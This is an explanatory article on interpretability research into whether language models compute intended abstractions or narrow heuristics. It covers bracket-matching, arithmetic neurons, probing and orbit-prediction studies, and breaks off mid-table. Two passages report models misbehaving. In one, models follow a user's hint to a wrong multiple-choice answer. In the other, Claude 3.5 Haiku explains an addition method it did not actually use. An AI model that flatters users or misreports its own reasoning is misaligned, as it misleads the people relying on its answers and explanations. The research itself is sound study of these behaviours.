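# Getting language models to use intended abstractions instead of next-token heuristics

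## Abstractions, heuristics and circuits in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Its designers usually hope it will do this by computing an *intended abstraction*, something general such as the proper nesting of brackets or a law of motion. It may instead use a *heuristic*, a narrow rule that gives right answers on familiar inputs without computing the intended abstraction. Both can work equally well on the training data, in which case the difference shows up only on new kinds of input. Researchers therefore try to find out which one a model is using, and to arrange training or alter the trained model so that it uses the intended abstraction.

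### From text to prediction

A model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Training measures the error in these probabilities with a *loss*, usually −log p(y | x, w), where x is the text so far, y is the actual next token and w is the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 if it gave it a probability of 0.99. The training software then computes the *gradient*, the direction of change in the weights that would increase the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. It then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

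Most language models today are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling):

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

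Here h is the stream as it enters the layer, and Attn is the combined output of several *attention heads*. At each position, a head gives a weight to every position it can read and copies information from the ones with high weights, so heads move information between tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately, transforming what is already in the stream and often supplying stored facts. Because each component only adds to the stream, the final stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. A last step converts that total into logits. Researchers can use this additive structure to study what one component contributed.

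A network's *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. A *representation* is the pattern of activations that encodes something about the input. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for *features*, which are directions or units in the activations that stand for a recognisable property. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the related behaviour.

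There are two common tools for finding features. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. If it succeeds, the information is there, though the model may make no use of it. A *sparse autoencoder* does not need a property chosen in advance. Researchers train it to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary,

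h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …,

where each φ is the direction of one feature and most of the strengths α are zero. Some features that come out of this procedure may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

A *circuit* is a small part of the network's computation that accounts for how it does one task. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which confirmed that it was using the intermediate step. A shortcut that skipped this step also ran in parallel. The tracing method gave satisfying insight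 on only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, so the result is evidence that such circuits exist but doesn't measure how common they are. It also shows that an intended abstraction and a heuristic can be active in one model on the same prompt, so an answer may not have a single mechanism behind it.

### What the stages of training change

Developers train a language model in stages, which all adjust its weights but use different signals to do so. *Pretraining* applies the next-token loss to a huge and varied body of text. *Supervised fine-tuning* applies much the same loss to a smaller set of demonstrations, such as good answers to users' questions, so that the model imitates them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a numerical reward, and the update makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

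Earlier research reviewed in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning often modifies existing mechanisms rather than building new circuits. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed one such case through the stages of training. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", and looked for the attention heads responsible when a model switched away from a correct answer. In three of the five models they examined, resetting eight heads to the values they had without the hint undid 69% to 92% of the switches. Resetting random sets of eight heads undid at most 8%.

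The heads were already present after pretraining. Most of the pretrained models followed hints in plain text, though they seldom answered correctly in chat format, even without hints. After fine-tuning on about 200 generic assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, one of these models followed hints in chat format as readily as a model fine-tuned on the full set of 939,000 examples. The final reinforcement learning stage strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. On multiple-choice questions, then, pretraining supplied the heuristic of following the hint, and the later stages changed when and how strongly the model used it. The finding may not extend far beyond multiple choice, because the same circuit played only a modest role in free-form answers.

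### Why training accuracy leaves the mechanism open

The weights affect the loss only through the model's output probabilities, so two settings of the weights that give the same probabilities on every training example have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently. An ordinary reward likewise depends on the answer, not on the activations that led to it.

*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) works out exactly, for a small case, how much a lookup table and a shared rule can differ while giving identical predictions. The task is addition modulo p, where the sum wraps round to zero at p as the hours do on a clock. For each of the p² pairs of numbers, the model gives probabilities to p possible answers. Those probabilities must sum to one, so they can vary in p − 1 independent ways. A lookup table stores every pair separately, so it can change in p²(p −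 1) independent ways, while a single rule shared by all the pairs can change in only p − 1. For p = 7, that makes 294 against 6. This matters in practice when something disturbs the mechanism, because one entry of the table can change alone, whereas a change to the shared rule shifts every sum together.

Models trained on ordinary text can also do a task with similar accuracy while differing in how many attention heads carry the answer. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small public language model, that differed only in their random seed. One task was completing sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that has not been repeated. All ten runs ended up 91% to 99% accurate. The researchers then searched for the smallest set of heads whose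 outputs, when replaced with those from a different prompt, made the model switch to that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the last run, the smallest set the search found had five.

The circuit can change even while accuracy stays steady. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy never dropped below 94% after step 20,000, but the share of prompts on which the best single head could carry the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. This doesn't establish that the model's rule changed, because one head and five heads might well compute the same rule and so agree on new inputs too. Showing that accuracy can hide a difference between rules requires a task where the rules are known and give different answers on some inputs.

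### The bracket task

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built such a task. A small transformer reads a string of brackets and outputs True or False. Write o(j) for the number of opening brackets among the first j symbols, and c(j) for the number of closing ones. For a string of n symbols there are two candidate rules:

- **Equal-Count** accepts the string if o(n) = c(n), so only the totals matter.
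- **Nested** accepts it if o(n) = c(n) and also o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j, so no bracket may close before it has opened.

Three short strings show where the rules agree and where they part. The running count is o(j) − c(j) after each symbol.

| String | Running count | Equal-Count | Nested | Kind of string in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Yes, labelled True |
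| `(()` | 1, 2, 1 | False | False | Yes, labelled False |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | True | False | No |

(The real strings all have even length, from 2 to 40 symbols. `(()` is here because it is easy to check by hand.)

Li and colleagues left out of training every string of the kind in the last row, which has equal counts but wrong nesting. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could reach perfect training accuracy either by counting or by checking the nesting. They then used the omitted strings as the test. These strings are *out-of-distribution*, meaning that the training data contained none of their kind.

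The team trained 270 models, varying the number of layers, the number of heads, the random starting weights, the order of the data and the strength of weight decay (which keeps weights small). Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind seen in training. On the omitted strings, the models fell into two main groups. One group accepted nearly all of them, consistent with Equal-Count, and the other rejected most of them, consistent with Nested. Sixty-six models followed Equal-Count perfectly, and 61 of those had only one layer. Three followed Nested perfectly, although 28 did so on at least 90% of the test strings. Models with three layers were especially varied, and many of them matched neither rule well.

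In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) later trained 100 new models on the same task and again found two peaks, with most models at Equal-Count. They could shift the proportions by re-weighting the training data.

Since the loss is tied, the outcome depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, the kinds of solution it tends to reach when the data allow several, and on a good deal of chance. No one-layer model learned Nested. In some configurations, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data moved accuracy on the omitted strings by more than 90 percentage points. The outcome can also change after a model has mastered the training strings, as many of the models that learned Nested did so long afterwards.

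Eighteen models instead judged the omitted strings by the first symbol alone, answering True if it was an opening bracket. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early training remained in these models, which had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. All eighteen had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. If they are right, a model can contain a heuristic that has no visible effect on inputs like those in training but takes over when the inputs change.

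### Who decides what is intended

In the bracket experiments, "accuracy" on the omitted strings means agreement with Nested. The researchers chose this standard, and nothing in the training data justifies it. For someone who only needs to count brackets, Equal-Count would be the intended abstraction, and Nested's answers on these strings would be wrong.

Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set, and that the developer's intent, which is rarely precise, singles one out. Their standard example is a classifier that is meant to tell cows from camels but instead uses the background, since cows mostly appear on grass and camels on sand. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reverses the roles in a similar example. If the task is to classify birds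 by habitat, the background is the relevant feature and the bird's shape is the distraction.

Bell and Wang reviewed how machine-learning papers justify calling a correlation spurious and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. The other grounds they found were that the correlation is irrelevant to the task, fails to generalise to new data, is not one a human would use, or does social or ethical harm. In a 2018 study that they discuss, a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, because its position differed between hospitals. All four grounds apply in that case. But a regularity that no human would use might still hold for every new patient, and whether it counts as spurious would then depend on which ground one cares about. So to claim that a model uses the "wrong" mechanism, one needs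 both evidence about the mechanism and a stated view of what the model is for.

Even on that view, it is easy to see why training produces heuristics. Counting brackets takes one comparison at the end of the string, whereas checking the nesting means tracking every position, and in these experiments Nested generally took longer to learn. Counting causes no errors until the model meets the kind of strings omitted from training. After that, the error rate depends on which strings it is given. Of the six possible strings with two opening and two closing brackets, only two are properly nested. At a length of 20 symbols, one in eleven strings with equal counts is properly nested, so a counting model given such strings at random would wrongly accept ten out of every eleven.

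Everyday advice can fail in the same way. In early 2026, a question spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most chat assistants recommended walking, though the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on versions of this question at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, with a trip to a coffee shop as a control. It measured only the models' answers and makes no claim about circuits. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking to the car wash, and they switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Preference changed with distance in much the same way for both errands, and needing the car only shifted it towards driving by a roughly constant amount. The rule "walk if it is near" works for the coffee shop but fails when the errand requires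 the car. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered "drive", but its preference also varied with distance. It got the car wash question right because it showed little preference for walking to either place, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

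## Measuring which mechanism a model uses

In the bracket task, the two candidate rules gave different answers on some strings, so a model's answers showed which one it followed. For most tasks, nobody has a complete list of candidate rules, and a model may combine several. Researchers therefore change something inside the model, or in what it learns next, and check whether the output changes as it should if the model uses the proposed mechanism.

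### Replacing an activation

The basic experiment is *activation patching*. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, explain it with the prompt "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. They first run the model on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and store its activations. Then they run it on "226 − 68 =" but overwrite the output of one component, such as a single attention head or MLP, with the stored value. If the component matters, the probability of 158 should fall or the probability of 38 should rise. They measure the effect as

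E = ½ · [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ],

where P is a probability before patching and P\* is the same probability afterwards. Suppose patching raised the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and cut that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6. The two terms would be 2 and 0.5, and the effect would be 1.25.

A large effect shows that the component carries something the answer depends on, but doesn't show what. To find that out, researchers need a hypothesis that predicts a particular new answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, handles questions like "what month is six months after August?" They suspected that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 into February. To test this, they took the part of the residual stream that carries the sum in "6 + 8 =" and put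 it into other questions about months. With the patch at layer 18, the model gave the month they predicted about as often as it answered ordinary month questions correctly. They also patched the other way, from month questions into addition prompts. In over 60% of cases the model then output the sum from the month question, such as 14 (or, oddly, 114), and it never named a month. This is evidence that the model doesn't step directly around a circle of twelve months, because that method would never produce 14.

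Researchers can also remove an activation, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. This is called *ablation*, and it is the usual way to check a whole circuit. The researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and calculate its *faithfulness*,

F = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where m is some measure of how strongly the model favours the right answer, and "nothing" means that they have ablated the circuit as well. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model.

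### Why a successful probe is not enough

Probing takes much less work than the methods above. A linear probe predicts a property from an activation vector h by computing g(Wh + b), and researchers only have to fit W and b. But fitting a probe changes nothing in the model, and as Barez and colleagues point out, the information a probe detects may be left over from earlier processing.

In the month questions, for example, probes find the months arranged in a circle in Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the word "August", in every layer, but the model does not seem to add six months by rotating around this circle. It combines the month and the number at the last token of the question, in layer 18, and Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25.

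In 2021, Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the task depended on it. Their method, amnesic probing, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes, removes the information that a probe reads and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba. Probes could often recover which broader category something belonged to, but changing the activations along the same directions only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

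A failed probe can also mislead. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the activations at the objects affected the final count even though probes could barely read a count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but patching the activations there had no effect on the output. So probes are most useful for suggesting where to intervene.

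### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues wanted to know whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or by remembering examples. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, all released in 2024 or earlier. The prompts were simple arithmetic problems using the four basic operations, and they analyzed only those that the model answered correctly.

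Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. In Llama3-8B this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. The team then looked at individual MLP neurons, which are the intermediate numbers an MLP computes. Each active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

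Many of these neurons followed recognisable patterns. One was active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, or when the result left a particular remainder after division by some number. For "226 − 68 =", several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the model's answer. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. It counted a match when the prompts that activated a neuron overlapped enough with the prompts the heuristic covers.

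A neuron might follow a pattern without affecting the model's answer, so the team removed all the neurons of one type at a time. On prompts that fitted that type's heuristic, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on other prompts. It did not fall to zero, partly because other heuristics still supported the right answer. Removing neurons chosen to match a particular prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of other heuristic neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from throughout training, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the team examined. The heuristics therefore did not replace an earlier algorithm, at least not after step 23,000, where the analysis began.

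The mistakes were harder to explain. The team expected the model to fail on prompts where too few heuristics applied, but the prompts it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. However, those neurons' combined push towards the right answer was a little weaker.

This is good causal evidence that the neurons matter. Whether they amount to something less than addition is harder to say. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models and Llama3.1-8B, and described an algorithm. In their account, a model represents a number a by its size together with its position on several circles,

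a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

which together form a kind of helix. To add b, the model turns each circle further, like the hand of a clock. As a test, they replaced GPT-J's real activations for a number with values computed from the fitted helix. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2, against 8.3 for the real activations. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, though, and they allow that the clock may be one method among several.

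The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that take part in addition for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Removing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Each neuron activates in a repeating pattern with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. A single neuron that responds to every odd sum is a heuristic. But if several neurons together indicate that a sum is odd, divisible by 5 and in the nineties, the sum must be 95. Enough narrow rules can jointly compute the intended abstraction over the range they cover, so finding the rules does not settle whether the model "really" adds. It is more useful to find out where the combined rules stop giving correct answers.

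Some evidence suggests that the rules are not tied to one way of writing a sum. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared arithmetic written in digits, words and computer code in three Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. Neurons shared by the three formats mostly kept the same broad role, but less often the same exact rule. A model can also have both kinds of mechanism. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) favours the explanation that models compare measurements using heuristics, but notes that its tests don't rule out an exact computation alongside them.

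Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. They defined the heuristic types themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the model. All the models they tested read a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that reads numbers digit by digit could more easily use the column method taught in schools.

### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a similar division of labour in a commercial model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable replacement for the model's MLPs, with 30 million features, and used it to graph which features influence which others on a given prompt. Because the replacement is imperfect and takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, the graph is a hypothesis, which the researchers test by changing features in the original model.

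For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel pathways. One estimates the sum by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other computes only the last digit, but does so exactly, using a feature that works like an entry in an addition table that says a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gives 95.

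The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. When they traced the model's answer of 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of the method it had described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A model's explanation of how it got an answer is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism it used, even when the explanation describes a correct method.

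The addition-table feature was also active in text very different from the prompt that revealed it, including astronomical tables, where the model had to predict the end time of an observation, and academic references. For a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can predict the year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the model were using the feature to add the last digits. Nothing in the reference looks like a sum, so the model must be doing more than completing familiar strings such as "36 + 59 =". It applies a narrow but correct rule of arithmetic across many kinds of text.

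### How a circuit depends on the prompts

To find a circuit, researchers choose a set of prompts that represent a task, estimate how much each connection between components matters on each prompt, and average the results. This assumes the model does the task the same way every time. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested that assumption in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately violating it.

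One experiment mixed prompts for two unrelated tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. In the box task, the model might have to complete "Box D contains the" after reading that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet when the standard method was applied to the mixed prompts, it returned a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, as good as or better than the separate circuits. Nearly all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. A circuit with high faithfulness can therefore contain more than one mechanism.

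The same thing can happen within a task. The team wrote variants of four tasks, changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter but not the task itself. In GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they then checked whether a circuit found on one variant still worked on another.

| Did the circuits work on each other's variant? | Pairs of variants |
|---|---|
| Both did | 43 |
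| Only one did | 86 |
| Neither did | 7 |

In one case, Rai and colleagues found a circuit by asking Qwen2.5-7B about the first object in a list. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on such questions, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The clearest evidence of separate mechanisms comes from the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other's questions. When only one circuit does, its mechanism may include the other. None of the seven pairs involved arithmetic, where the circuits worked both ways in three of the five pairs and one way in the other two.

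The proposed remedy is to group prompts on which the same connections matter, then look for circuits. This largely separated the variants in all seven clear cases. In the subtler cases, it was not consistently better than random grouping.

Ablation itself can also make a circuit behave in a way the model does not. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, re-examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit was thought to find the name that occurs twice, suppress it and output the other one. They added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the sentence, so that both names occurred twice and this method should have failed. The whole model still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time, and the circuit on its own preferred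 "Mary" by a wider margin than the whole model did.

The test method caused this result. To isolate the circuit, the researchers had ablated every path outside it, which left the second "John" as the only word that could reach the heads that detect repetition. This in effect determined which name the circuit would suppress. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the same components and 85% to 92% overlap in the connections. The model was reusing its circuit, but the accepted explanation of how the circuit worked did not cover the new sentences.

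### The inductive bias probe

Another approach leaves the internals alone and tests how a model learns. If a model has learned to think of its inputs in terms of some underlying state, such as the position of the pieces in a game, then it should readily learn new tasks that depend on that state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a measurement, the *inductive bias probe*. Despite the name, it does not involve a classifier trained on activations. In its simplest form it has five steps:

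1. Choose the states that the model ought to be using, and write φ(x) for the state that input x leads to.
2. Make many small datasets. In each one, give every state a label of 0 or 1 at random, so that inputs in the same state always share a label.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Record each copy's predictions on the same new inputs.
5. Check how often the predictions agree for pairs of inputs in the same state, and for pairs in different states.

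Write m_D(x) for the prediction of the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. The two scores, for respecting state (R-IB) and distinguishing state (D-IB), are

R-IB = the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − the probability that m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

where the probability is over datasets and pairs of inputs.

As a small example, suppose a counter starts at position 1 on a line with two positions, and every input is a sequence of two moves. Let u and v be the random labels for positions 1 and 2. Suppose the dataset contains only "right, left" with label u and "stay, right" with label v. One learner could explain these labels by the final position, and another by the first move. A third learner ignores the data and always predicts 0.

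| Moves | Final position | Learner using position | Learner using first move | Constant learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, left | 1 | u | u | 0 |
| stay, stay | 1 | u | v | 0 |
| right, stay | 2 | v | u | 0 |
| stay, right | 2 | v | v | 0 |

The labels u and v are equal in half of the datasets. The learner using position always makes the same prediction for the two inputs in the same state, so its R-IB is 1. Its predictions for inputs in different states agree half the time, so its D-IB is 1 − ½ = ½, the best expected score with random labels. The learner using the first move makes the same prediction for inputs in the same state only half the time, so its R-IB is ½. Of the four pairs of inputs in different states, two always get matching predictions and two get them half the time. The average is ¾, so its D-IB is ¼. The constant learner has a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0, which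 is why one needs both scores. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores in their published results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

#### Orbits

The best-known result comes from a transformer with 109 million parameters, which the team trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions it had not seen. Newton's laws determine those positions from the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so these make up the state.

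Because the state is continuous here, the researchers used a more general version of the probe. They fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the state, and measured how similar each copy's predictions were for different pairs of orbits. They compared the results with those of an "oracle", a learner given the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

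They also fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the search was run on the predictions of an oracle given the same examples, it found the correct law every time, so the examples and the search method were adequate. Training on pairs of bodies with similar masses did not help. They tested only one kind of model with one training objective, though, and other design choices change the result.

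#### A line and a board game

The team tested five kinds of network on two simpler worlds, the line from the example above (with up to five positions) and the board game Othello. In Othello, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the board. After training, the models' top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and at least 99% of the time in Othello. Their scores on the inductive bias probe were much weaker. The table gives the results for a transformer and for an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time. "Untrained" means that the copies started from random weights.

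| Model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training on millions of Othello games made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. But pretraining did help it judge which player had more pieces. After fine-tuning on that task, the pretrained transformer was 96% accurate and the untrained one 75%. The probe scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 500 examples per dataset instead of 100, the transformer's D-IB in Othello rose to 0.85, while its R-IB fell to 0.58. The method measures only what a model generalises from when it has little data, not whether it represents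 the board at all.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that models that weren't generalising from the state might be using something coarser, the set of legal next moves. On a line with five positions, the middle three allow exactly the same moves, and two different Othello boards can too. The researchers therefore calculated D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same moves and 0.63 on pairs with different moves. All five kinds of network, in both worlds, were worse at distinguishing states that allowed the same moves. When models were fine-tuned to reconstruct the Othello board, they often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

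This is unsurprising given the training objective. On the line, the simulated moves were chosen at random from the legal ones, so a model only needs to know which moves are legal to predict the next one. It has to track its position well enough to know when it has reached an end, but the loss doesn't directly train it to distinguish the middle positions from one another when it learns something new.

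The inductive bias probe is also limited because researchers must specify the states before they can test for them. A low score rules out one candidate but doesn't show what the model uses instead. Researchers can find that out only if they think of the right alternative to test, as they did with legal moves.

### Older models and current ones

All of these experiments used small or older models. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, most of the arithmetic work used models with 6 to 8 billion, and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024. Current models are far better at mathematics, but strong performance does not show how they do it. Frontier models are also harder to examine.

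Heuristics found in an old model don't limit what a current one can do. Even older models with similar mechanisms differed widely in ability. Kantamneni and Tegmark found helical number representations in all three models they studied, but the models' accuracy on two-digit addition was 77% for Pythia-6.9B, 81% for GPT-J and 98% for Llama3.1-8B. Those models had to give the answer immediately. A model that can write out its working may follow an exact procedure over many steps, even if each step depends on heuristics.

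Vafa and colleagues also tried the force problem on three larger models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's path and ten values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to predict the rest. Most predictions were poor. But this was a small test on five solar systems, with examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, and it is weak evidence of what later models would do.

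## Changing the architecture and the training objective

Vafa and colleagues' orbit model predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without learning to generalise from the forces that move them. More data of the same kind might not have changed this. The alternative is to change the architecture or the training objective so that the network can learn the intended abstraction more easily. Architectural changes include the form of the inputs and how much of the preceding sequence the network can use. The objective is the quantity that training minimises.

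### Three changes to the orbit model

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, began with how the orbit model received its coordinates. Vafa's team had cut each axis, which ran from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Each token had its own embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that started out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but their initial embeddings were no more alike than those of bins 1 and 7,000, so the model had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

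The model learned positions only roughly. Liu and colleagues looked for a direction in the embeddings along which each coordinate increased steadily, and measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. R² was about 0.86 for both coordinates. When they plotted a circular orbit using the positions in the embeddings, it appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on the distance between two bodies, so a model that locates them poorly will have difficulty computing the force. The embeddings might encode the positions in a less direct form that this test misses, but the team showed that other settings can produce a good linear map.

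To find out what such a map requires, they trained small transformers on a simpler problem, points moving back and forth along a line in a sine wave. With V bins and D training tokens, the misfit followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33).

More data improves the map, and more bins make it worse because each bin gets fewer examples. Doubling the number of bins, V, multiplies the right-hand side by 2^1.33, or about 2.5. To cancel that, the amount of data, D, has to grow by a factor of 2^(1.33/1.15), or about 2.2.

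The team fitted this formula to runs with 64 to 1,024 bins and roughly 6,000 to 100,000 tokens, and it does not hold far outside those ranges. For the orbit model's 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it gives a misfit of about one in ten million, but the actual misfit was 0.14. Orbits are a different kind of data, but even on sine waves, progress slowed markedly with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more than longer embeddings did.

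Too few bins make the predictions coarse. The other option is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points have similar inputs from the start, and train it to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the true position. Vafa's team had tried this and found that bins worked better. A model generates an orbit by feeding its own predictions back in as inputs, so errors build up. Bins limit this because every prediction must be one of a fixed set of values. Without them, Liu and colleagues' simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

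Their remedy was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target exact:

L = Σᵢ ‖ rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀) ‖²

Here r is a position, f is the model, ε is random noise and σ sets its size. The model learns to predict well from a slightly wrong history, which is the only kind it has when it generates an orbit by itself. In tests where it received 50 points and generated the next 50, σ = 0.1 worked best. With well-chosen noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every amount of data. Without noise, they could still lose to bins when data was plentiful, which may explain the earlier result.

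Even with good coordinates and stable predictions, the model could have been predicting in either of two ways. It could fit an ellipse to all the past positions and continue along it, or it could work out the force on the planet and update its motion. Liu and colleagues call the first method Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Newtonian method needs only the last two positions, since the difference between them gives the velocity and the current position gives the force. The team therefore varied how many past positions the model could use, and searched its activations with linear probes for the quantities each method requires. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes.

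| Property | Model sees 2 positions | Model sees 100 positions |
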